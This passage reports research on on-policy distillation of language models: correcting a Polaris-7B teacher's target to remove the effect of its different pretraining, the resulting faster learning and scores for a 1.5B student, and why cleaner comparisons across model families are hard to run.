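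Xu, Sang and colleagues (*Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of the teacher's origin by keeping Polaris-7B as the teacher for the 1.5B student and changing only the target. They applied the same correction that the OPDArena researchers had used to remove the effect of a larger model's pretraining. The initial KL divergence between the student and the corrected target was about one-fifth of that with the ordinary target.

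The student also learned faster with the correction, scoring 47.9% in mathematics after 100 updates, while the best score with the ordinary target was 46.5%, after 195. The two students ended up at a similar level, so Polaris-7B's different pretraining seems to have slowed the student's learning more than it limited the level it reached. The correction helped more when three teachers trained the student together, raising the mathematics average from 29.4 to 33.5, though the average for science and instruction following fell from 16.5 to 15.2.

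A teacher the same size as the student but pretrained differently would separate the two causes more cleanly. Li, Zuo and colleagues explain that such a test is hard to run because models from different families also differ in architecture and tokenizer, and pretraining several models that differ only in their training text would be prohibitively expensive.
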